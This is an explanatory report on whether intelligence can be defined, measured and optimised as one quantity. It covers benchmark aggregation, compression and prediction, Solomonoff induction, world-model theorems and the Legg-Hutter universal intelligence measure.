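# Is intelligence a single quantity that can be specified and optimised, and how would success in creating it be recognised?

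## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence is the field that tries to build machines that can do what counts as intelligent in people and animals. It took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Müller's *Philosophy of AI*, the organisers conjectured that researchers could in principle describe learning and every other feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. The conjecture leaves open what intelligence is. Some researchers take it to be a single quantity that a person, an octopus and a computer program have in different amounts, and that engineers could define once and then increase. Others take the word to cover a collection of abilities (finding the way home, holding a conversation, proving a theorem) that have no common scale.

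Part of this disagreement is real, and part comes from confusing four things. A definition of intelligence states what the word means. A measure is a procedure for assigning numbers to systems. A training target is a quantity that a designer raises or lowers by changing a system. A test of success is an observation that people accept as settling whether someone has created intelligence. Having any one of these does not provide the other three.

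### Definition, measure, target and test

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that when scientists replace a loose everyday word with an exact one, the replacement is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. It should resemble the old usage in most cases, be exact, be simple, and help in formulating laws. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these criteria to definitions of intelligence, which can then be compared even if none of them is right or wrong. Chen rejects "time taken to run 100 metres" because, although exact, it is about something else. Some loss of resemblance can be acceptable, as when zoologists dropped whales from the category *fish* and got a more useful concept that matched ordinary speech less closely.

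Carnap also found that some words stand for two concepts. "Probability" meant both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and he thought no broader concept covered both. If "intelligence" is such a word, it has no single correct definition.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) addresses the objection that a formal definition merely redefines intelligence without showing that machines have it. The paper replies that this objection presupposes a "real" intelligence that the formula misses, although no consensus definition exists. This only partly answers the objection, because people who cannot agree on a definition can still agree that some abilities, such as sprinting, are not intelligence.

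Even if everyone accepted a definition of intelligence, they might still have no way to measure it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula that no computer can evaluate. They defend this by comparing intelligence to randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, but a statistician can only check a finite list of regularities. If statisticians defined randomness as passing those checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed, and the definition would be worthless. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept imperfect tests of it. To build a working score from the formula, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had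 to choose a programming language for generating the test problems, a limit on computing time and a length for each trial, none of which the definition specifies.

The opposite situation, having numbers without a definition, is more common. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring observed that when many people take a ready-made intelligence test, their scores vary widely. Their scores barely change when they repeat the test, and the differences between them stay roughly the same when they take another one. Researchers can establish all of this before anyone has defined what the tests measure.

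A related modern measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) into one scale by jointly estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. The units are conventional, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to those two. The index is a good way to track progress on the benchmarks it includes, but it does not establish whether the quantity it measures is intelligence.

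Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that distinguishes the broad concept people start with, the explicit definition they narrow it to, the instrument they build, and the measurements the instrument yields. The scheme helps separate the question of whether the definition captures what people cared about from the question of whether the instrument captures the definition. Disputes about a model's score often involve both questions.

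Using a measure as a training target can make the measure less reliable. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote on the models, and deliberate training on the benchmark's own datasets as manipulation of the vote. This training raises a model's rank without necessarily making it better at other tasks.

A target can also be specified exactly even though hitting it shows nothing about a system's intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever a system does. Even a system that does nothing gets a perfect score there.

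The famous test of success is Alan Turing's imitation game. Turing thought it futile to search for a definition of thinking, and in 1950 he proposed the game instead. A human interrogator converses by teleprinter with a person and a machine, and the machine counts as thinking if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. Müller reads a pass as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since some intelligent humans and animals cannot type. Whether it is sufficient depends on whether intelligence is only a matter of behaviour or also of what goes on inside. A machine can only pass or fail, so the game does not measure degrees of intelligence, and the result varies with the judges. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed, and one judge explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

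### When one number can rank systems

Most public claims that one AI system is more intelligent than another rest on a single score that combines results from many tasks. Whether such a score means anything depends partly on arithmetic. For example, three systems might each attempt three tasks marked out of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on task 1 |
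|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 55 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 40 | 41.7 | 43.8 |

With equal weights, B beats A. Put half the weight on the first task and a quarter on each of the others, and A beats B. Nothing about the systems has changed between the two columns. Write $w_1, w_2, w_3$ for the weights. A is 30 points ahead on task 1 and 5 ahead on task 3, and 40 behind on task 2, so A comes out on top exactly when

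$$30w_1 + 5w_3 > 40w_2.$$

If tasks 2 and 3 share the remaining weight equally, the leading model changes when task 1 gets about 37% of the total. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) includes this dependence on weights in its formal description of a benchmark, where each model has a list of results, one per criterion, and each choice of weights produces its own ranking of the models.

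C, however, comes last in both columns, and it would come last under any other weighting that gives every task some positive weight, because A and B each beat it on all three tasks. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The dominant system scores higher under every positive weighting, since each term in its weighted sum is at least as large as the other's and at least one is larger. But if each system is better than the other at some task, either can come first, given enough weight on a task it does better.

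So dominance ranks only some pairs. Mathematicians call such a relation a *partial order* if, whenever X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is also above Z. In the example, A and B both rank above C, but neither ranks above the other.

One number can therefore rank systems without controversy when dominance already puts them all in order, because the number only has to match that order. Otherwise the ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted, and the weighting needs a reason. Sometimes a purpose supplies one; for example, a firm whose work is half task 1 should prefer A. In *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue that if an intelligence test's total score is only a weighted sum, the choice between such sums is pragmatic and rests mainly on what they predict. A believer in one universal quantity needs a weighting that holds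 for all purposes, which is a stronger requirement than either of these.

Adding more tasks does not solve the problem. If the three systems are given a fourth task on which C scores 70, A 65 and B 50, C no longer has to come last. Ties aside, an extra task can break a dominance relation but never create one, so a broader range of tasks leaves fewer pairs that can be ranked by dominance.

Besides the weights, someone must choose whether to average at all. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that averaging assumes all the task metrics are alike, as though ten points on one task were worth ten on another. One way to avoid this assumption is to use a majority rule, which counts only which system wins each task. A beats B on two tasks out of three, so a majority rule puts A first, while the plain average of the same scores puts B first. With three or more systems, majority rules can produce a cycle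 in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows that in many realistic benchmarking situations no such cycle arises and majority voting gives a consistent ranking, though that ranking still depends on who chose the tasks.

### Agents, rewards and program length

Several of the later definitions share four terms. An *agent* acts, and its *environment* responds with observations. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. In many set-ups the environment also returns a *reward*, a number whose total over time the agent tries to maximise.

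Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2). A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the coins and payout rules are the environment, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. But if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better. A player who keeps count will notice this and switch, and will win more on average than one who always guesses 1.

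A *loss* measures how wrong a model's output is, so training reduces it, whereas training increases a reward. If a program forecasts one head and two come up, the loss might be the squared error, which is 1 here. Rewards and losses are both *training signals*, the feedback a designer uses to change a system.

The remaining two ideas come from the theory of computation, and they matter because they promise a way to weight tasks without consulting anybody's tastes. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer, with unlimited memory, that can run any program. Fix one such machine, $\mathcal{U}$, as the reference. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes the machine produce it:

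$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical string of a trillion coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The same idea explains why 10 is the natural continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but it is longer to write down than "add two".

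Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, because each machine can run a fixed translator program that imitates the other, and the translator's length does not depend on $x$. For long objects the constant is negligible. For short ones it can be larger than the differences of interest, so the choice of machine still matters. No program can compute $K$ for every object. The obvious method is to try all programs in order of length, but some of them run forever, and no general procedure identifies which.

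### From one quantity to many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places researchers on a spectrum from what it calls intelligence realism to pluralism. Intelligence realism holds that intelligence is a real phenomenon and a single one. The dispute is over whether it is single, so "the single-quantity view" is a plainer name. The paper breaks each position into three claims.

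| | Single-quantity view | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal computational process, which different systems implement more or less well | Several processes that no common measure unites |
| How it can be known | Scientific investigation can discover the universal process | Each process makes sense only within the setting in which it developed |
| Whether systems can be compared | Systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate the process | Comparisons across systems are impossible or meaningless |

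People who accept one claim in a column usually accept the others, but they don't have to. Oldenburg and colleagues describe someone who believes in one underlying process but tests each domain separately because no universal measure is feasible yet. They also note that someone can believe in an optimal algorithm without ranking all systems on a single scale, since different systems might be best under different limits on memory or time. Someone who holds the single-quantity view could therefore accept, in principle, that A and B above cannot be ranked against each other.

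Many authors take a position between the two poles, sometimes uneasily. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, but a page in the book's online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, answers no. It adds that there is a clear, qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between machines and humans. These claims are consistent, because one system can dominate another, meaning that it is at least as good at every task and better at some, without any common scale. But humans don't dominate chimpanzees across all tasks, because chimpanzees are better climbers. The claim must therefore concern either a narrower class of tasks or every weighting of tasks that a sensible person would choose, and it matters a good deal which tasks are included or favoured.

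This report discusses five views of intelligence: that it is prediction and world-modelling, the ability to achieve goals, efficiency in learning new skills, what test scores have in common (the psychologists' *g*), or many abilities with no common scale. People who hold these views disagree about whether a general algorithm for intelligence exists, whether a training signal can specify intelligence, what the evolution of intelligence shows about training, and what evidence would show that someone had created it. The last question also involves rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

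## Intelligence as prediction and world-modelling

One view is that intelligence is the ability to predict. This appeals to anyone who wants intelligence to be a single quantity, because prediction quality can be measured as one. If a system assigns probabilities to what comes next in a stream of data, a standard formula can combine those probabilities with the actual outcomes to give a single score.

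The best argument for the view is that predicting varied data well requires modelling the processes that produce it. A stream of data might mix till receipts, chess games, court judgments and weather reports. A predictor that has learned only how often each digit occurs needs about 3.3 bits to encode each digit of a receipt's total (a bit is the information in one fair coin toss, and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$), while one that can add up the items needs almost none. In the chess games, the rules exclude most moves, and judging the position well narrows down what a strong player will do. Simple shortcuts improve the score up to a point, but only arithmetic, chess skill or legal knowledge can remove the remaining errors. If the stream is varied enough, no shortcut covers all of it, so the system with the best score must have captured the underlying processes in some form.

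### Why prediction is compression

The formula comes from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. As *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) explains, an optimal code for a message $x_1 \dots x_n$ uses

$$-\log_2 P(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

bits, where $P$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the message. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before, so the cost is a sum with one term per symbol.

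For a sequence of 100 symbols, each A or B, a predictor that gives both letters probability 0.5 has a loss of one bit per symbol, or 100 bits in total. If it gives 0.9 to the correct letter every time, its loss is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.152$ bits per symbol, or about 15 bits in total. Overconfidence also increases the loss. A predictor that gives 0.9 to the right letter 90 times and to the wrong letter ten times has a loss of about 47 bits. If it gave 0.99 to the same guesses, its loss would be about 68 bits, because each mistake would add 6.6 bits.

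Arithmetic coding gets within a bit or two of these lengths. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each symbol, keeps a slice whose share of the interval equals the probability predicted for that symbol. After 100 symbols, each predicted with probability 0.9, the slice is about 0.000027 wide, and 17 binary digits are enough to specify a point inside it. The decoder runs the same predictor and recovers each symbol by checking which slice contains the point. A compressor can also be used as a predictor, by running it on the text so far plus each possible continuation and giving more probability to the continuations that produce shorter output.

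So a compression contest is a prediction contest. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea of testing machine intelligence this way to a text-compression benchmark that Matthew Mahoney proposed in 1999, and to the Hutter Prize. Marcus Hutter, who co-developed the universal intelligence formula, set up the prize in 2006 to reward better compression of an extract from Wikipedia. The size of an entry includes the decompression program, because an entrant could otherwise hide the whole extract in it.

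The choice of text determines how much each ability counts, because an ability is weighted by the number of bits it saves in compressing that text. Being able to add up receipts saves very little in an encyclopaedia, and being able to read faces saves nothing. The single-quantity view therefore requires either a text that everyone accepts as fair or a way of predicting every possible stream of data.

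### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting every stream in 1964. His method predicts the next bit of any binary sequence, and it goes like this:

1. Run every possible program on the reference machine.
2. Give a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Discard the programs whose output does not begin with the data observed so far.
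4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, in proportion to their weights.

Write $M(x)$ for the total weight of the programs that fit the data $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\mathcal{U}(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$, and the sum leaves out programs that only add unneeded bits to a shorter one. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$.

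Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints alternating zeros and ones forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and only the longer one remains. The method favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones in advance.

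Its main attraction is a guarantee. Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the vote among programs is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, in which a predictor $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a proof of the guarantee that takes one line. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so the mixture gives every sequence $x$ a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms,

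$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu),$$

where $\xi$ is the mixture. If the shortest program for some rival predictor is 1,000 bits long, the mixture will never spend more than 1,000 bits above the rival's total, however long the sequence runs. Over a million symbols that is a thousandth of a bit each. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter also bounded the gap in errors between the method and a predictor that has the true probabilities, and he later built an ideal agent, AIXI, on top of it.

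No computer can carry out the method, for the same reason that none can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by adding each program's weight when its output matches $x$, but nobody can tell how much weight is still missing.

More computing time would not fix this. Sterkenburg gives a version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For every predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence that the predictor never learns to predict. At each step, the program generating the sequence runs the predictor and chooses a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less.

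Proponents reply that Solomonoff's method can still be a gold standard, which real systems approach as they get more computing power. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because for any working prediction algorithm, one can choose a reference machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's method.

If every algorithm counts as an approximation, the label does not distinguish good predictors from bad ones. Rathmanner and Hutter would restrict the choice to "natural" reference machines, which have no built-in bias towards particular complicated strings, but they concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Choosing a reference machine therefore raises the same problem as choosing how to weight tasks.

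The same problem affects claims about today's systems. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weighting. One of its central results is that the approximation never exceeds $M(x)$, but a quantity that is zero everywhere also meets that condition. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that good compression is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but is not evidence of it, because cruder statistical methods also exploit regularities.

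### Compression and test scores

Language models are compressors, because the loss that training reduces is the average code length of the text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues tested them on images and speech. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. These figures leave out the model itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla would lose badly under the Hutter Prize's rules, which count the model's size.

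In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues then tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured how many bits per character about thirty public models each needed for outside text, and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. The correlation was −0.881 for HellaSwag (common-sense completion), −0.890 for MMLU (exam questions) and −0.951 for TriviaQA (trivia). The correlations are negative because fewer bits mean better compression.

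*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated Huang's comparison of compression and test scores for programming, and found a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line. A more serious problem is that Huang's models differed in size, data and computing power at the same time, and increasing these tends to improve both compression and test scores.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, compared models that differ much less: 85 versions of one 24-layer network, all trained on the same documents in the same order. The versions differed in their tokenizer, the software that cuts text into the units a model reads. The choice of tokenizer also changed the parameter count, which ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion. The correlation between bits per byte and score was +0.02 on a grammar benchmark, −0.22 and −0.28 on two coding benchmarks,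 and −0.30 on school mathematics. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

The two findings are compatible. The spread of scores across these 85 models was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the spread across repeat runs of a single model, so strong correlations were unlikely, although the least noisy benchmark also had the weakest correlation. Compression seems to track large differences in test performance between models but to be a poor guide to small ones.

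Schaeffer and Koyejo also explain why a model that needs fewer bits to encode the correct answer to a multiple-choice question may not be more accurate. Some of those bits go to answering in the expected form, some to choosing the right option and some to spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the choice. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits between tokenizers came from the form of the answer.

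### Some bits matter more than others

A total prediction score gives every bit of information equal weight, regardless of how much it matters to the task. In a video from a car's dashboard, nearly all the information is in shifting leaves, gravel and reflections, while whether the child on the pavement is about to step into the road is a single bit. A system could improve its total prediction score for a long time without getting any better at predicting the bit that matters for driving.

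Much of the leaves' movement is noise that nobody can predict, so a predictor with unlimited capacity that keeps improving must eventually learn to predict the child as well. But a real system has limited capacity, and a score that counts all bits equally rewards using that capacity on the leaves.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who long led AI research at Meta, accepts the objection. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes that a system should instead predict the consequences of its actions in an abstract representation. An encoder turns the present observation into a summary $s_x$ and a later observation into a summary $s_y$. A predictor then estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$ and the action taken, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and $s_y$. The encoder can leave out the leaves, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. To act, the system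 tries sequences of actions in this world model and picks the one whose predicted results best meet its objective.

Predicting learned summaries of observations, rather than the observations themselves, gives up the single number that made prediction attractive. An encoder that maps every observation to the same point makes the prediction error zero, even though the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and he adds terms to the training objective that keep the summaries informative. Even without collapse, each system's error is a distance in its own representation, so two systems' errors can't be compared the way two code lengths for the same text can, and someone still has to compare the systems by what they can do.

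### Whether capable agents need a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the term "world model" for predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

Some researchers have doubted that intelligent agents need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply look and react. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent cannot reliably meet goals with many steps without a world model.

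Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another. The agent can reach every state from every other, always sees the full state, and follows a policy without randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate each of these transition probabilities. If the true value is $p$, the estimate is off by at most

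$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 when $n = 101$ and 0.024 when $n = 1001$.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, to find out how often a lever opens a door, we give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: the door opens on at most 30 of 100 pulls, or on more than 30. A competent agent pursues the likelier outcome, and its first move reveals which one that is. We then estimate the probability by moving the threshold until the agent switches.

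Richens and colleagues show that their result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. The bound is also weak for rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the event's probability.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes and to less general agents.

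The theorem shows that a certain kind of competence requires predictive information, which the policy must contain whether or not the agent plans with it. This is a weaker claim than the prediction view makes, because the theorem does not show that predictive information is enough for competence. For example, a system could have an accurate model of chess but no way to choose a move.

### Whether good predictors learn the underlying law

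Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned what produces the data. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

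Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and three did not include distance. When the same search was applied to the outputs of a predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

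Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned from lists of moves usually proposed legal ones. But when they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often recovered only enough to predict the next move, producing a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit failure to the set-up. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without telling the model which bins were neighbours, which it learned only partly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Given the last 100 positions, their model encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, and given only the last two, it encoded the forces almost exactly, as in Newton's. They chose two because Newton's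 law determines the next position from the previous two, so the design already supplied part of the answer.

The ellipse-fitting model predicted better, which is awkward for the view of intelligence as prediction. The model was less sensitive to noise, and a deeper account offered no predictive advantage on this data.

Defenders of the prediction view can answer that the data were too narrow. Ellipses predict planetary orbits well but don't help with falling apples, tides or a comet that passes close to Jupiter. For data that included all of these, one law of force would be much simpler than a separate rule for each. The argument for the prediction view always depended on varied data, and neither team tested any. This answer is fair, but it leaves open how varied the data must be. Until someone can specify that, a high prediction score on its own is weak evidence that a system has found the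 underlying law.

### Surprise and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston applies the idea of prediction to living things. According to his free-energy principle, organisms perceive and act so as to minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log P(o)$ under the organism's own model, the same formula as code length. A brain cannot usually compute this directly, so on Friston's account it minimises an upper bound, the free energy:

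$$F = -\log P(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big).$$

Here $q(s)$ is what the organism currently believes about the hidden causes $s$ of its observations. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far those beliefs are from the ones the organism's model implies. The organism can reduce $F$ by revising its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

The obvious objection is that an animal that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) answers that surprise depends on the animal's model, and evolution has given most animals a model in which they eat, move about and meet other animals. A cave fish will stay in the dark because its model fits the dark. But if an animal's model gives a day without food a probability of one in a thousand, such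 a day carries about ten bits of surprise, so the animal will leave the room.

This answers the objection, but it changes what the score measures. The organism's expectations now include its needs, so low surprise means that it gets what it expects, and a fish in a cave can score as well as a fox in a forest. Language models avoid this problem during ordinary training because someone else chooses their text. A system that chooses its own observations could improve its prediction score by choosing ones that are easy to predict. Prediction quality can therefore rank such systems only on data that none of them controls, or once someone has specified what they are supposed to achieve.

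## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Another way to quantify intelligence is to measure how well a system achieves its goals. A system might predict badly in general and still achieve them. Measuring intelligence this way requires a way to score success at one goal and a way to combine the scores for many goals. The early programs that pursued goals had neither, but they did have a general method.

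### Problem solving as search

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It treated a problem as a search through *states*, such as the positions of the pieces in a puzzle, using *operators* that turn one state into another. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet use the operator, it worked first on the smaller goal of making the operator usable.

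Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where they need to be is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start, so the parent needs a working car, which requires a new battery, which requires telephoning a repair shop.

The same procedure proved theorems in logic and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which made it look like a general method of thinking. But for each task a person first had to decide what counted as a state, list the operators, name the differences that mattered and fill in the table. The program had no way of determining, for example, that the distance to the school matters and the colour of the car doesn't.

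Search cannot make up for a badly framed problem, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. With ten operators available at every step, there are $10^{40}$ sequences of 40 steps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, observes that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, even with more computing power. Progress has come from knowledge that narrows the search. People supplied that knowledge to the General Problem Solver, so part of the credit for its successes belongs to them.

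### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a score for success that ignores how the system works. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

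An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and one in the best 1 in a million scores about 20. The score measures how surprising such a good result would be if nothing had steered towards it.

The formula does not specify whose ranking to use. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses comes first in some ranking, which would give the coin 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what happens. If we know that a chess player wants to win, we can predict how her games will end without predicting her moves. Attributing preferences to the coin does not help us predict the next 30 tosses.

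We also choose the space of outcomes. Six books can stand on a shelf in 720 orders, so putting them in alphabetical order takes about 9.5 bits. If we count only two equally likely outcomes, sorted and unsorted, it takes one bit.

Readers of the essay soon objected that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals, and that the score does not reflect how many attempts a system needed. A program that generates a million random designs and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits, and so will an engineer who produces an equally good design on the first attempt. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than raw optimisation power, but the essay has no formula for efficiency or rule for adding up bits from different domains.

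Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include efficiency. Newell and Simon required intelligent behaviour to occur within some limits of speed and complexity. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of the definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Under their measure, an agent scores higher if it learns from less experience, but the amount of computation it uses doesn't affect its score.

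### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter supply a rule for combining domains. They begin with a single environment, written $\mu$, and an agent with policy $\pi$. Even in one environment, comparing agents can require a decision about how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per turn from the start, while another spends 80 turns exploring at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails by 900 to 936. To avoid having to choose a weighting, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's expected total, $V_\mu^\pi$, is then between 0 and 1.

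They then include every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so the weights can't all be equal. Legg and Hutter base them on simplicity: each additional bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight. The sum is the agent's universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor. An agent in an unfamiliar world should prefer simple explanations of what it observes, and agents that do so score better on average in a test weighted this way, though they aren't guaranteed to succeed every time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one the player says yes to, but will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

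Suppose there were only two environments, X with complexity 3 and Y with complexity 5. Their weights would be $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$.

| Agent | Expected reward in X | Expected reward in Y | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.106 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.081 |

B has the higher unweighted average, but A scores higher on the measure because a point of reward in X counts for four times as much as one in Y. The measure also rewards learning. If a third agent could identify its environment without losing any reward, and then act as whichever of A and B does better there, it would score 0.8/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.131.

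The measure also ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that looks two turns ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter show why with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward now, while climbing gives nothing now and a larger reward on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will choose to rest.

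It is less clear how people would rank. Legg and Hutter concede that the human brain is quite specialised for information from the human senses, and that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If people did score below simple programs, most readers would conclude that the formula did not match what they mean by "intelligence", not that the programs were more intelligent.

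### AIXI

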